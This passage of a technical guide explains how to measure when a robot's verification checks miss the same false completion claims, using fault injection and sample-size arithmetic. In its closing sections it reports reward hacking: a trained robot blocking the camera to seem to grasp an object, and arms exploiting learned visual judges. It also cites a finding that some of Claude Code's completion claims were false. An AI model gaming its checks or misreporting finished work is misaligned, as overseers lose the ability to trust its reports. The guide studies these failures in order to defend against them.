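3. **Establish the truth separately.** This takes the same kind of separate scorer as the false-claim rate does. Agreement between the checks isn't enough. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments treated matching outputs as correct, and so could have overlooked errors that both programs made.
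4. **Count each combination of verdicts** and compare the joint misses with the number expected from independent errors.

These invented results cover 200 false claims that a mug was in the sink:

| | Depth check misses the error | Depth check catches it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the error | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Detector catches it | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Of the 200 false claims, the detector misses 20% and the depth check misses 15%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same six claims (3%), but they miss the same 18. The correlation between their misses is about 0.42. The depth check misses 45% of the errors that get past the detector, which is a more useful figure than the correlation. A developer who relied on the depth check's overall miss rate of 15% would expect only a third as many errors to get past both checks as actually do.

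The developer should then look at the 18 cases. If 15 involve glass, the robot needs another test for glass, such as touch. If all 18 come from one afternoon when the camera was out of position, the robot needs a calibration check. The developer should also make the same table for true claims, because the checks can reject those together and cause needless stops.

With three or more checks, comparing pairs isn't enough. Each pair could have only a few joint misses, yet all three checks could miss the same few cases. The developer should therefore also count the false claims that pass every check.

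### Inject faults

A fault that defeats all the checks may never occur in ordinary use, so the developer has to introduce it deliberately. Starting with recorded data is safest because the robot doesn't move.

| Fault to inject | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|
| Repeat one camera image for ten seconds | The software marks every check that used it as untested |
| Turn the stored camera angle by 2° to 5° | A test against a fixed marker fails |
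| Delay the images by half a second, then by two seconds | The software notices that the arm is in the wrong place |
| Move the sink in the stored map | A new measurement disagrees with the map |
| Replace the kettle with a similar steel jug | At least one check rejects the report or abstains |
| Hold the mug just above the bottom of the sink | The final check notices that the gripper hasn't let go |

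The developer should inject each fault both when the report is true and when it is false. If the mug is in the sink, a frozen image showing it there still leads to a correct verdict, so the developer won't see the weakness.

Fault injection shows what happens once a fault is present, but to judge how much the fault matters, the developer also needs to know how often it occurs. Suppose 10% of tasks end in a false claim and three independent checks each miss 5% of them. A false claim would then pass all three in one task out of 80,000. If the camera also freezes in one task out of 1,000, and half of those tasks end in a false claim that passes every check, the freezes would let false claims through in one task out of 2,000, about 40 times as often as the checks' independent mistakes.

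### How many cases are enough

Finding no joint misses in a small test is weak evidence that the checks rarely fail together. If a test of n independent cases finds none, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the joint miss rate is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a joint miss, the true rate could still be 1%, which is four times the 0.25% that independence would predict for two checks with 5% miss rates.

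Each case has to be a false claim, because a true one contains no error for the checks to miss. *RUIBench* found that 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false. At that rate, collecting 300 false claims takes about 1,150 completion claims. If only 5% are false, it takes 6,000. The cases also have to differ from each other, because 300 images of one mug in one position may amount to little more than a single trial.

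Even a test of 1,200 false claims with no joint miss would only just support a limit of 0.25%. If the true rate were exactly 0.25%, a test of that size would find at least one joint miss 95% of the time, so the developer would probably need a larger test to confirm the limit. If three checks are supposed to miss only 0.0125% of false claims together, the test needs at least 24,000 false claims.

Staging failures makes these numbers more manageable, but staged failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the developer should report the two groups separately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a failure could kill someone, the required failure rates are so low that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent. A robot that works near people therefore also needs limits on force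 and speed that don't depend on its reports being true.

### When a robot trains against its own check

A joint-error rate can go out of date when the robot learns, especially if the check supplies its training signal. Training then rewards any behaviour that passes the check, including failures the check misses.

In one example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

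The same problem now occurs with AI judges. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained on a VLM's verdicts. On an assembly task, the VLM's scores rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. A developer who also measured real success would notice the mismatch at once.

The problem is harder to notice when real success also rises. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from a visual model called Robometer, and compared this with training on the simulator's measurement of the drawer. Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%.

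| Training signal | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% before training to 24% after training with Robometer and to 10% after training with the simulator's measurement. Success rose in both cases.

Robometer had seemed reliable beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures little happened, which made them easy to score. When a success was paired with a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

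The effect follows from how this kind of training shifts behaviour. If training also penalises large departures from the original policy, the ideal result is

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the robot closer to its original behaviour. The next table uses the arm's approximate starting rates, invented scores and a β of 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share after |
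|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.8 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 33% |

The check scores the right drawer higher than the wrong one, but training still nearly doubles the wrong-drawer failures because they replace other failures that score far lower. A failure can therefore become more common even when successes score higher, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

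A developer can look for this before training by grouping the robot's existing attempts by outcome and comparing the groups' average scores. Luo and colleagues used this rule in nine studies, and its prediction was right every time. On a task with coloured cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

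They also found a way to fix this. For each attempt, they redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, then had Robometer score those images. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer no longer appeared to have made progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Developers can also keep at least one check, such as the wrist force reading, out of training so that the robot never learns to satisfy it.

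But keeping a check out of training doesn't keep its miss rate constant. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a cube in a tray, using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. A VLM judged the attempts, but its verdicts didn't influence the training.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
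| Attempts that ended with the arm still holding the cube in the air | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the VLM accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts with such a failure that the VLM accepted | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained robot was safer overall because far fewer failures got past the VLM. But the VLM now missed half of the robot's remaining failures. More of these failures had the cube just below the rim of the tray, where the camera couldn't see the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the VLM accepted 148 of 160 attempts with the cube held below the rim and none of 160 with it held above.

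As a kitchen robot gets better at putting mugs in the sink, most of its remaining failures could be mugs held just below the rim. A developer who measured how often the checks missed the same failure on the old robot would then underestimate the rate for the new one. The developer has to repeat the count after each update and stage extra cases close to the boundary between success and failure.
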